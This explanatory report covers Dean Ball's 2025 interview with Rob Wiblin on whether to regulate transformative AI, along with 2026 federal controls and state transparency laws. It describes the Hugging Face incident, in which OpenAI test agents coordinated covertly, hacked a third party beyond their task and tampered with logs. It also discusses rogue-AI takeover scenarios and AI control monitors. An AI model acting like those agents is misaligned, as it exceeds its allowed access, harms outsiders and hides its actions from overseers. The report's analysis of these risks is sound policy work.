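# Dean Ball and Rob Wiblin on waiting to regulate transformative AI

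## The interview and the risks each man saw

Dean W. Ball is an American policy analyst who expects artificial intelligence to transform society and opposes most of the laws proposed to control it. In the autumn of 2025, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for about three hours on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and focuses particularly on the risks of AI. Ball thought that machines would soon outdo the best humans at all intellectual work, feared what this would do to ordinary people, and took the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. Wiblin asked him how he reconciled these views with opposing most efforts to control the change.

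The two men spoke on 24 September 2025, and 80,000 Hours published the podcast episode on 10 December. Ball was then an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and wrote a newsletter called Hyperdimensional. He had recently left the White House after five months as the main staff writer of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 programme for AI policy. In the episode he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". Wiblin, who studied economics, counts himself in the AI safety camp, most of whose members want rules in place before the most dangerous systems arrive.

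On 18 June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, Ball announced that he would join OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 6 July. He leads a new team there, Strategic Futures, which works on the company's policy towards catastrophic risk and on its internal governance. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter and that he could disagree with the company in public, though he expected no stark disagreements and warned that he might have to stay silent about lawsuits against it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. The interview with Wiblin took place nine months before the move, so it is better evidence of what he thought as an outsider than his later statements are.

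Much of the conversation refers to two Californian measures. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from "frontier" models (the most capable general AI systems), would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut such a model down. Ball opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Its 2025 successor, SB 53, requires the companies that build frontier models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. Ball supported SB 53, having decided by then that the dangers were closer than he had thought.

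### Why Ball thought rogue AI unlikely

Wiblin began by asking Ball how likely superintelligence is to arrive within 20 years, and how likely people are then to catastrophically lose control of it. Ball put the first probability at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". By superintelligence he meant AI that is robustly better than the best humans in all cognitive domains, and he expected it in five to ten years or a little longer. He did not mean the almost godlike machine he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which could invent working nanomachines by thought alone. He had already objected to that picture in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Where I Stand on the Biggest AI Issues*, arguing that knowledge depends on constant feedback from the world, so even a very fast mind has to wait for results and find the capital to act on its ideas.

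On the second question, Ball gave no figure but rated the chance of a model "going rogue", in the sense of deciding by itself to harm humans and becoming an enemy of humanity, as quite low but not zero. He thought loss of control in a looser sense had already happened, and suggested that humanity lost control of technology 200 or perhaps 50,000 years ago. Hardly anyone who saw the first iPhone in 2007, he said, could have foreseen Uber or the part he thinks the phone played in making Donald Trump president. Wiblin did not accept the looser sense as a substitute for the strict one. He thought that how plausible people find the rogue scenario is probably the best single predictor of their views on AI governance. Later in the conversation, he put his own estimate of its probability at around 10%.

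Ball's main reason was about incentives. He said that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are companies, not countries. War is expensive, kills people and leaves the world poorer on balance, while smarter people and societies tend to look for arrangements that benefit everyone. He therefore thought that if an AI of roughly human level did want resources and power, it would try to create enormous amounts of economic value.

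That is a decent argument against a violent uprising, but a much weaker one against the wider fear, because a machine that got rich would still hold power that nobody had chosen to give it. Ball largely granted this. He imagined AIs as a "meta character" in world history, much as journalists write about "the market" today, with a profile that humans would only partly write, and he said he didn't know whether that would count as loss of control. He also admitted that it would be very hard to tell whether the AIs creating wealth were aligned (had goals that match what people intend) or misaligned. If so, years of peaceful growth would be poor evidence of safety. Trade is also better than force only while the other side has something worth buying. Ball later described a future in which AI does every cognitive task better than humans, and it is much less clear why a selfish AI would go on trading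 with them then.

Wiblin replied with a scenario that involves no uprising. Armies hand more and more decisions to AI, because it decides faster than people and nobody wants to fall behind, until a single system controls most of a country's military and can stage a coup from the inside. Ball answered that during his months in government, the difficulty was getting the armed forces to use AI at all. Their equipment comes from many vendors and does not interconnect. The defence company Anduril makes software called Lattice to link it, but Ball expected the job to take 15 or 20 years even if Lattice succeeds, and some American nuclear submarines will not retire until the 2050s. Wiblin pointed out that a government could hand over the decisions anyway. "We could," Ball said, but he thought it would be unwise without proper oversight, and he doubted that any leader in a democracy would have a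 reason to do it. He found autocracies harder to predict. Wiblin added that a person who wanted to seize power would find an obedient machine army attractive.

Wiblin had the better of this exchange. Old hardware is a fair answer to stories in which a machine takes over in a night, but it protects a country for perhaps a decade, since by Ball's own dates superintelligence arrives in five to ten years and the wiring takes 15 or 20. After that, the country depends on the good sense of its leaders, about which Ball could only guess. His view of the pace of military adoption has also changed. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he counted military adoption among the Action Plan's successes and cited Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, for shrinking missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. Two months later, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* on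 OpenAI's website, Ball (2026) wrote that states may soon be able to use force at home and abroad without cooperative soldiers or police. He worries there more about the people giving the orders than about a machine that disobeys them, but a version of the handover he once found hard to picture is now one of the starting points of his work.

The remaining route to a sudden takeover runs through research. If AI can do all the work of an AI company, each better model speeds up the making of the next, and Wiblin noted that some people expect 10 or 20 years of progress to fit into a week or a month. Ball agreed that this automation had begun and would go further, but he expected several brakes:

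- Models would soon be able to write code and run many experiments. He thought it a more distant prospect that a model would have a big idea and pursue it for weeks or months.
- AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments. The companies were already short of computing power, and he expected them to stay short for at least five years and quite possibly ten.
- He did not believe, as he had told the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that the supply of better algorithms is close to infinite. Each line of improvement follows an S-curve, rising fast and then flattening, so automation would take researchers up many small curves more quickly without removing the plateaus.

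Wiblin did not challenge this and moved on to the timing of regulation. The brakes are real, but they affect how fast AI improves and give no reason to think a powerful system would behave well. Ball said he was very uncertain about what happens once fully automated researchers exist. They may arrive soon, since OpenAI has publicly set March 2028 as its date for one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Ball's point about big ideas is also hard to reconcile with his forecast on the podcast that enhanced versions of existing models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. If models can do that, it is harder to treat deep, sustained research as a job for humans. By June 2026 Ball still leaned towards gradual progress but wanted to "measure twice and cut once", and he had taken an interest in ways for companies to coordinate a slowdown without breaking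 competition law.

### The futures that worried him more

Ball had little patience with people who say that AI will simply go well. He thought they mostly meant that GDP will go up, and he agreed that it would be much higher in 2040. For most of the history of capitalism, growth had been a decent guide to wellbeing because capital and labour were in balance. Ball called that balance "technologically contingent" and thought AI could upset it.

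He sketched a future that might follow, in which AIs would do nearly all the office work. A few officials at the top would have odd political fights with one another, a few people would own the AI companies, and some others would make a living from bottlenecks that still require a human, such as a lawyer having to appear in court. For the vast majority, work would come to resemble a gift economy in which people do things for each other. His examples were home healthcare, religious practice and sex work.

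Ball cited the invention of farming as a precedent. Judging by nutrition, bone density and height, hunter-gatherers seem to have been better off than the farmers who came after them, who did backbreaking work under whoever owned the land, and things did not improve for a very long time. Ball said that historians dispute this and that he is no expert, but he found the evidence persuasive. Wiblin did too, and he thought the tech industry underrates it, since there have been only a handful of technological revolutions and one of them was probably very bad for human health. Wiblin added that, as far as he knew, nobody had described an attractive society after superintelligence that would not quickly fall apart, which he found "very troubling". His summary credits Ball with this remark, but on the recording Wiblin makes it.

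The comparison with farming may understate the danger, because landowners needed peasants, while the people in Ball's scenario have no labour to withhold. Ball made this argument himself in August 2026, when he called concentrated power the largest and most serious long-run risk. Rulers have always depended on many people to fight, administer and pay taxes, but a state with automated forces, funded by the output of data centres, might not. In his 2024 essay, by contrast, the biggest threat to the West that he named was a debt crisis, as AI drove up demand for capital and therefore interest rates.

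In the interview, Ball described the same fear in terms of companies. If OpenAI had a market value of $50 trillion, he said, "that is a really big problem for us". He pointed to South Korea, where by his rough recollection 30 families own the companies responsible for about 60% of GDP. This worry first drew him into AI policy, as a defender of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, because wide access would spread power. But he acknowledged that open source might turn out to be terrible.

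He had no such doubts about misuse, meaning people using AI to cause harm: "Of course that's a real threat model, obviously." He mocked the idea that holding the terrorist liable after a pandemic would be enough, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He thought AI companies have some responsibility to guard against harms that everybody has discussed for years. He wanted layers of defence against a biological attack and expected none of them to be perfect. These included safeguards on the models, checks on who orders synthetic DNA and what it could make, monitoring for new pathogens, and fast vaccine production.

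Wiblin still thought Ball was calmer than Ball's own beliefs justified. He argued that once a country no longer needs people to work or fight, companies, oligarchs or some government will by default end up in control and tolerate no threat to their position. "I am fearful of that for sure," Ball said. He wanted to preserve liberty, agency and property but did not have all the answers on how, and he thought changes on this scale might be outside anyone's control. He cited the philosophers Michael Oakeshott and Friedrich Hayek, who described society as a ship with no destination and no one steering, and said that accepting this made him feel at peace. But he conceded that humanity would probably have died out long ago if everybody had taken that attitude.

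### A 10% chance of rogue AI

Wiblin asked Ball what policy he would choose if he did fear rogue AI. Ball began with the extreme case of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and who, in Ball's telling, thinks alignment could take a century to solve. Ball said a global pause on AI follows naturally for anyone that confident, though he considered one effectively impossible. He thought milder assumptions led to a policy nearly as drastic, in which governments would have to monitor all the world's computing power and license access to large amounts of it, as if it were uranium. He couldn't see how this would work, since computing gets more efficient every year. In his view, treating rogue AI as the real threat meant accepting global governance, limits on what people may do with their computers, and far more surveillance of private life.

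Wiblin wasn't sure that any of this followed. He liked the 10% figure partly because it is close to his own estimate and partly because it makes the danger well worth reducing while leaving room for other values. Somebody who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely will consider only desperate measures, but at 10% one looks for measures that require little sacrifice. He suggested research on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and on alignment, possibly some requirements on training data, transparency rules for companies, and "AI control", which uses AI monitors to stop other AIs from, for instance, taking computing power for their own purposes.

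Ball accepted the whole list as "beneficial under a wide variety of different circumstances" but returned to his objection. He said that if one person with malicious intent can build a rogue AI and destroy the world, the situation resembles nuclear weapons and calls for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Wiblin suggested that well-behaved AIs with more computing power might fend off the bad ones, but he said it was hard to see how more chips would help if a rogue AI released a new pandemic. Ball agreed that this was the problem, but offered pathogen surveillance as a partial answer. Wiblin mentioned Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity specialist whose team believes that simple physical barriers such as masks and walls could probably protect people even from engineered viruses.

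By this point Ball was describing something close to what Wiblin had asked for. He wanted some way to see how the leading companies handle their gravest risks, whether through transparency or a supervisory body, and he hoped good practice would spread to enough other developers. He said the threat of misuse would justify many of the same steps, so people could agree on them without first settling how likely rogue AI is. That is real progress, and it undercuts his earlier claim, because the measures he endorsed are ones that a person worried about rogue AI would want, and they involve no surveillance of the world's computers.

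Ball and Wiblin still disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind. Ball thought a rogue AI was "pretty unlikely to just happen" and that somebody would have to make one on purpose. If that is true, the danger comes from a malicious builder who will ignore every transparency law, and control over computing power is the obvious tool. Wiblin's measures suit a leading company that produces a dangerous system unintentionally. The two men did not debate which case is more likely, or how much the less burdensome measures would reduce the risk. If those measures halved the risk from Wiblin's figure of 10%, a 5% chance of catastrophe would remain, and someone who believed that number might well consider licences again.

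### The Hugging Face incident

Some evidence on accidents came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and the agents were all trying to get past a test of hacking ability.

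The attack counts against Ball's belief that somebody would have to make a rogue AI deliberately. Nobody at OpenAI ordered it, and the company did not know it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The attack also fits badly with his hope that intelligence tends towards deals that benefit everyone, because the agents cooperated with each other to harm a third party. His point that the physical world is being wired up slowly did not apply, because the target was online.

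The incident is much weaker evidence for the catastrophe that he rated unlikely. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in METR's findings shows that they were hostile to humanity. *On the Loose* (2026), from Ball's old think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, called them an early example of AI that has "gone rogue" but pointed out that their weights, the numbers that make up a model, never left OpenAI's computers. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's there, reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, a distinction that Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses. The agents don't meet the first part of that definition, but they come uncomfortably close to meeting the second, since some of them tampered with activity logs to hide what they had done, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts.

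Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the word "rogue" altogether, because it draws attention away from the decisions of OpenAI's managers and could thwart investigations opened by California's attorney general and others. The two readings are compatible. Wiblin's cheap measures address the kind of accident that better management could have prevented. No single event can refute Ball's estimate of "quite low", because it isn't a number, but anyone who shared that estimate for his reasons ought to have raised it somewhat after July.

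Ball had started at OpenAI on 6 July, the day before the week METR examined began. On 20 August, before METR published its report, he wrote that the incident had shown agents going beyond their assigned tasks and building on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither foreseen nor authorised. He added that people are right to be concerned about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control. He gave no new estimate of the odds, and he still ranked concentrated power as his first concern.

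## Whether to regulate early or wait

Ball's deep fear of concentrated power made him wary of strict early laws, though the same fear might well lead others to want them. He thought an ambitious early law could lock in a bad arrangement and so, "in a Shakespearean fashion", bring about the world it was meant to prevent.

### Ball's case for waiting

Ball's argument begins with the fact that rules persist. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in Hyperdimensional the same month as the interview, he wrote that every policy contains somebody's guesses about the future. In his view, those guesses often turn out wrong in subtle ways that nobody could have spotted beforehand, yet they remain in the law. He was confident that the vast majority of American statutes would still be on the books in 2030.

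He also thought guesses about AI are worse than most. Nobody knows what form the technology will take or how its makers will earn money. AI companies might sell a commodity, as utilities do, or dominate their market, as Standard Oil did, and these outcomes call for different laws. Lawmakers writing a large rule have to assume one of them. If they choose wrong, companies and regulators will have organised themselves around the mistake by the time anybody wants to fix it. So Ball would allow "small things" now and leave ambitious ones until people understand more.

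He gave open-source models as an example. A law that discourages open release would help the handful of companies he worries about, but it might also be wise, since he wasn't sure that open models are safe. The example supports him less than he thought, because doing nothing can also be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if the government later bans publishing such models, whereas the ban itself could be repealed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, points out that users can easily strip the safeguards from an open model, and Kahn thought an open model that could carry out hacks on its own was probably only months away.

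Ball's other example was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job as a person does. He imagined a future model learning to operate an unfamiliar construction machine by trial and error. Engineers might achieve this with an enormous context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), in which case Ball thought governance would hardly change. Or they might find an algorithm that lets a model update its own weights while in use, which he called "a whole different set of risks". A safety test before release is weak evidence of how such a model will behave after six months of updates.

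This is a better example, but a legislature that knows about both possibilities can write a law that covers both, for instance by requiring new tests whenever a model's weights change. Ball's problem is much harder to solve for possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Ball also wanted more confidence to recommend a public policy than to make a personal bet. He was willing to bet on his picture of the future in financial markets, where he only had to guess at asset prices. But a policy can affect millions of people, and being "60 or 70%" confident was not enough for him to recommend one with real downsides. In his essay he expected transformative AI between 2029 and 2035, though he wouldn't have been at all surprised if it came much later. In the meantime he favoured "no regrets" measures, which help whether or not the big breakthroughs happen. He had designed the AI Action Plan on that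 principle, and some critics faulted it for avoiding hard choices.

Finally, he expected AI to change government itself. He hoped for a much smaller state, more like that of the 18th century, with machines running the administration and people making the political decisions. He saw little point in adapting ageing institutions to govern a technology that he expected to transform them, and preferred to wait and see what new ones become possible. But people will have to build those new institutions, and the old ones will have to govern in the meantime, which may include the most dangerous years.

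### Wiblin's case for starting early

Wiblin was willing to pass rules that might not be necessary for a couple of years. His main worry was that a government that waits until a danger is visible may not have time to write the rules and set up a way to enforce them. Ball replied that a democratic government is supposed to react to the impulses of its people. He added that, in his experience, the American government finds it very hard to do anything else. This may be a fair defence of reactive government, but it doesn't address the case where the reaction comes too late. Ball's only answer to that was to name some fields, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, in which he too would act ahead of time.

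Wiblin also saw early rules as a way to learn. A government could behave more like a tech company, which ships a product, watches the reaction and improves it year after year. Ball did not respond to this directly, and Wiblin conceded that legislatures tend to pass rules and then stop paying attention to them.

Later in the conversation, Ball gave two examples of what happens when lawmakers go first. He said the European Union's AI Act amounts to 110 pages of "Do a good job with AI", and that officials and companies have been asking each other what that means ever since. Colorado modelled a law on parts of the Act and keeps having to delay it. These examples show waste better than they show lock-in, because a state that postpones a bad law is correcting it, however clumsily. Presidents can undo executive rules even more easily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that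 the Biden administration put model weights under export control and that Trump rescinded the rule after returning to office. Lock-in is therefore a serious objection to a broad statute, but a fairly weak one to a rule that the next president can cancel.

Wiblin doubted that waiting would bring clarity, because the situation is always changing and there will never be a perfect moment. Ball did not respond to this on the podcast, but his essay suggests a reply. He was waiting for experience rather than for the situation to settle, and he thought the range of sensible policies had already widened considerably in two years. A reader objected in the comments that inaction also commits a country to a path. Ball's essay predicted a populist backlash and a coarser politics of AI, so a government that waits may learn which policies are wise just as it loses the ability to pass them. Ball has no good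 defence against this problem, because it follows from his own forecast.

Wiblin's last argument was that a policy adviser who leaves out his best guesses may serve people badly. He compared this to medicine, where patients sometimes ask a doctor what she would do in their place and get an answer that differs from her official recommendation. Ball answered that even as "emperor of the world" he wouldn't do some of the things he suspects may be necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions and thinks everyone should distrust theirs. Wiblin asked whether he meant that holding back gives the best expected result, given the risk of error, or that it is wrong to force one's views on others. Ball said he meant both.

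The libertarian reason has to be judged separately. The appeal to expected results doesn't justify 60 or 70% in particular, because the confidence needed depends on how much harm would come from regulating too early or too late.

### A worked example

The following calculation is the author's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a government can pass a rule early, and that the rule fits the real threat with probability p. If it fits, it averts harm H. If it doesn't, it averts nothing and costs L. A government that waits will know enough to write a rule that fits, but it will have the rule in place in time only with probability q. Acting early is then worth pH − (1 − p)L on average, and waiting is worth qH. Acting early wins when

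(p − q)H > (1 − p)L

The middle of Ball's range gives p = 0.65, though he was talking about his whole picture of the future, not the fit of one rule. If a misfit is half as bad as the harm (L = 0.5H), acting early is better only when q is below 0.475. If people can easily correct a bad rule, so that L = 0.1H, acting early is better whenever q is below 0.615.

Ball and Wiblin could therefore agree on the 65% and still disagree about what to do. Neither gave figures for L or q, but Ball thinks L is large because mistakes persist, and he seems fairly comfortable with q because he thinks governments are meant to react. Wiblin fears that q is low and hopes that practice will keep L small.

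The calculation leaves out a lot. It ignores rules that fit partly, treats a late rule as free and perfectly designed, and gives the government only one try, so that a bad early rule prevents a good late one. That last assumption is lock-in at its most extreme. Suppose instead that after a misfit the government still has the same chance q of getting a good rule in place in time. Acting early then wins when p(1 − q)H > (1 − p)L, which is a much easier test to pass:

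| Cost of a misfit | Early wins if q is below (one try) | Early wins if q is below (second try possible) |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5H | 0.475 | 0.731 |
| L = 0.1H | 0.615 | 0.946 |

So the persistence of laws gives Ball a strong argument only where a bad early law would get in the way of a better one, and he would need to show that for the particular law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Ball's record on the two California bills shows how waiting can work. In 2024 he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks, but he wasn't confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support a law. In his first article on SB 1047, he accused California of trying to strangle AI. Late amendments softened his view, though he still moderately opposed the bill.

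He also said publicly that he would change his mind if models could reflect, catch their own mistakes and backtrack. Within about a month of the amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Ball experimented with it for a few weeks, decided it was the breakthrough he had described, and became more confident that the catastrophic risks were real. A year later he supported SB 53.

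Ball told Wiblin that not much had been lost between the two bills, since there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. He also thought it was healthier for public life that the second bill caused so little controversy. But one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for waiting, because even someone who accepts Wiblin's figure of around 10% for catastrophe would expect most years to pass without one.

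OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047. He signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. California already had a bill to work from and a prominent critic who had changed his mind, yet more than a year passed between the signal from o1-preview and a law in force. That delay was tolerable, but a similar one might not be if AI research speeds up.

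Ball's method also depends on a warning that outsiders can see. He could try o1-preview himself, but companies now use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes policy commentator Dave Kasten, who noted that Anthropic had released its powerful Mythos model internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

### The exception for cryptography

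Ball accepted early action when the threat is well defined. His main example was post-quantum cryptography. He said there was "basically mathematical certainty" that quantum computers could break existing cryptography. (This applies to the public-key methods that secure most internet connections, not to all encryption.) Experts could therefore design replacements before anyone had built such a computer. The federal government has set standards for them, and Apple already uses post-quantum cryptography in iMessage. Ball thought biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar cases, though less clear-cut.

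This is an easy case in the terms of the worked example. The threat is so well defined that p is high, and L is tiny because a cryptographic standard restricts nobody's research and does little harm if the threat never comes. An early law on AI development would usually have a larger L and a lower p, so it needs a stronger justification.

### The federal controls of 2026

The most revealing test came in June 2026, when the federal government suddenly wanted to control frontier models but had no law on them. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which ones counted as "covered" models. The agencies also had to design a voluntary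 scheme in which developers could show covered models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that nobody had used export controls on access to an AI model before. He thinks the department probably relied on a power to require a licence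 by letter, without public consultation.

The two sides gave very different reasons for the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

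The government lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June, according to Kahn. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

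Ball had criticised the executive order as soon as Trump signed it. Transformer quotes him calling it a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and calling the decision to classify the details "egregious". On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right and that the voluntary scheme was really involuntary. He also argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that AI companies recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay hurts them, and that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". By then Ball had announced his move to OpenAI, whose model the government was holding back, so this argument also suited his future employer.

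In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that month, he complained that the government had given about 90 minutes' notice. He had spent months assuring foreigners that America would not turn off its models in a fit of anger, and then it did. He attributed the decision to real security fears, a lack of knowledge about AI and hostility between the government and Anthropic, but couldn't tell how much each contributed. He did not blame the officials much because, he said, about 20 people were improvising a new system and 15 of them had little background in AI. He wanted Congress and the public involved because a small group deciding in secret makes brittle decisions.

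Much of this supports his distrust of government. Officials used the most readily available tool, changed their explanation within days and kept the rules secret. If Congress had passed a licensing law in 2024, the same people might have had a stronger tool. The controls also had effects that outlasted them, so even a rule that lasts less than three weeks can evidently create some lock-in. Kahn reports that customers, especially in Europe, now see a need for fallback options, and that more American businesses are talking about open models, the best of which are Chinese.

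On timing, though, the episode favours Wiblin. Ball's case for waiting assumes that later rules will be better informed, and the rules in this episode were not. The worked example makes the same generous assumption; if late rules fit the threat only half the time, the value of waiting halves. The threat was not a surprise, either. Ball predicted in a September 2025 essay that malicious hacking with AI would be unmistakable by about the end of 2026, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that dangerous cyber capabilities had arrived roughly when he expected. He was wrong about the political response, having predicted that government would do "very little". He now thinks the Action Plan could have given officials more explicit advice on what to do when things get scary and "how not to panic", which is close to what Wiblin had been asking for.

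A modest law could have helped in June by setting out what evidence the government needs before it blocks a model, who examines that evidence, and how a company can appeal. Congress had only a discussion draft of a frontier AI bill at the time. Anthropic called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Rozenshtein argues that Congress will have to supply clear standards and a defined procedure if Washington wants to switch models on and off. Ball's argument about lock-in hardly applies to a law of this kind, because it restrains officials as well as companies and can be written without guessing what form AI will take.

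## Transparency rules and supervision of AI companies

Disclosure laws also depend little on guesses about what AI will become. Ball wanted them immediately, and Wiblin agreed, having included them in his own list of cheap measures.

### Why Ball makes an exception for disclosure

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball gave two main reasons for transparency rules. Disclosure lets the public and the government see what companies do to measure and reduce catastrophic risks, and what they find. It also makes the companies think harder, because a court may later use what they published to decide whether they were at fault. Ball thought a government could demand too much transparency, but he didn't think AI rules were close to that point.

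Courts may soon test his second reason. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The lawsuit gives AI companies good reason to be careful about what they publish. But it could also make the documents worse, since a company that expects to be sued over its promises may have its lawyers remove the firm ones.

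Ball also wanted each company to publish the values and behaviour it intends for its model, how often the model actually conforms, and what the company is doing to raise that rate. OpenAI calls its document on intended behaviour a model spec. The rate matters because a model that is meant never to deceive users, but obeys in 99% of tests, still deceives in one test out of a hundred. He thought this disclosure would help with everyday harms as well as with alignment.

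Wiblin described Ball as also outspoken in favour of protecting whistleblowers. Ball did not dispute this, but he did not argue separately for the protections. They complement transparency rules because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published safety report is false.

### What the state laws require

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

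Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Large developers must also:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, review it every year and follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
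- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.

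Only the attorney general can seek fines, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that an earlier version allowed $10 million. The fines are too small to deter companies much, so the law depends mainly on publicity and on other lawsuits that a damaging disclosure might prompt.

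Each company also writes its own framework. Breaking it is illegal, but the company may weaken it at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The definition of an incident is narrow, because three of its four categories require actual harm, mostly death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so probably only the fourth category could have required OpenAI to report it. That category covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents did tamper with logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that met the definition.

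SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing staff working on critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to managers or the authorities. Large developers must give those staff an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the new protections. The law does not include Ball's model specs. A company must publish a model's intended uses, but not how the model should behave or how often it behaves that way.

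New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that closely follows SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, so that a company now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

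Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. New York also passed an audit requirement at first, but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

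| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

In December 2026, only the Californian law is in force.

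### Which companies the rules should cover

All three laws begin with a compute threshold. Ball had tried to keep the threshold out of SB 53 and told Wiblin that lawmakers would come to regret it. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, had made the full argument two months before the interview. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047. Models of its kind also improve when given more time to think about each question, which training compute does not measure.

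They also think the threshold is hard to apply. For example, it may be unclear whether to count the computing lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Two states could decide differently, so that the same model is covered in one and exempt in the other. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention artificial data. Finally, some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff.

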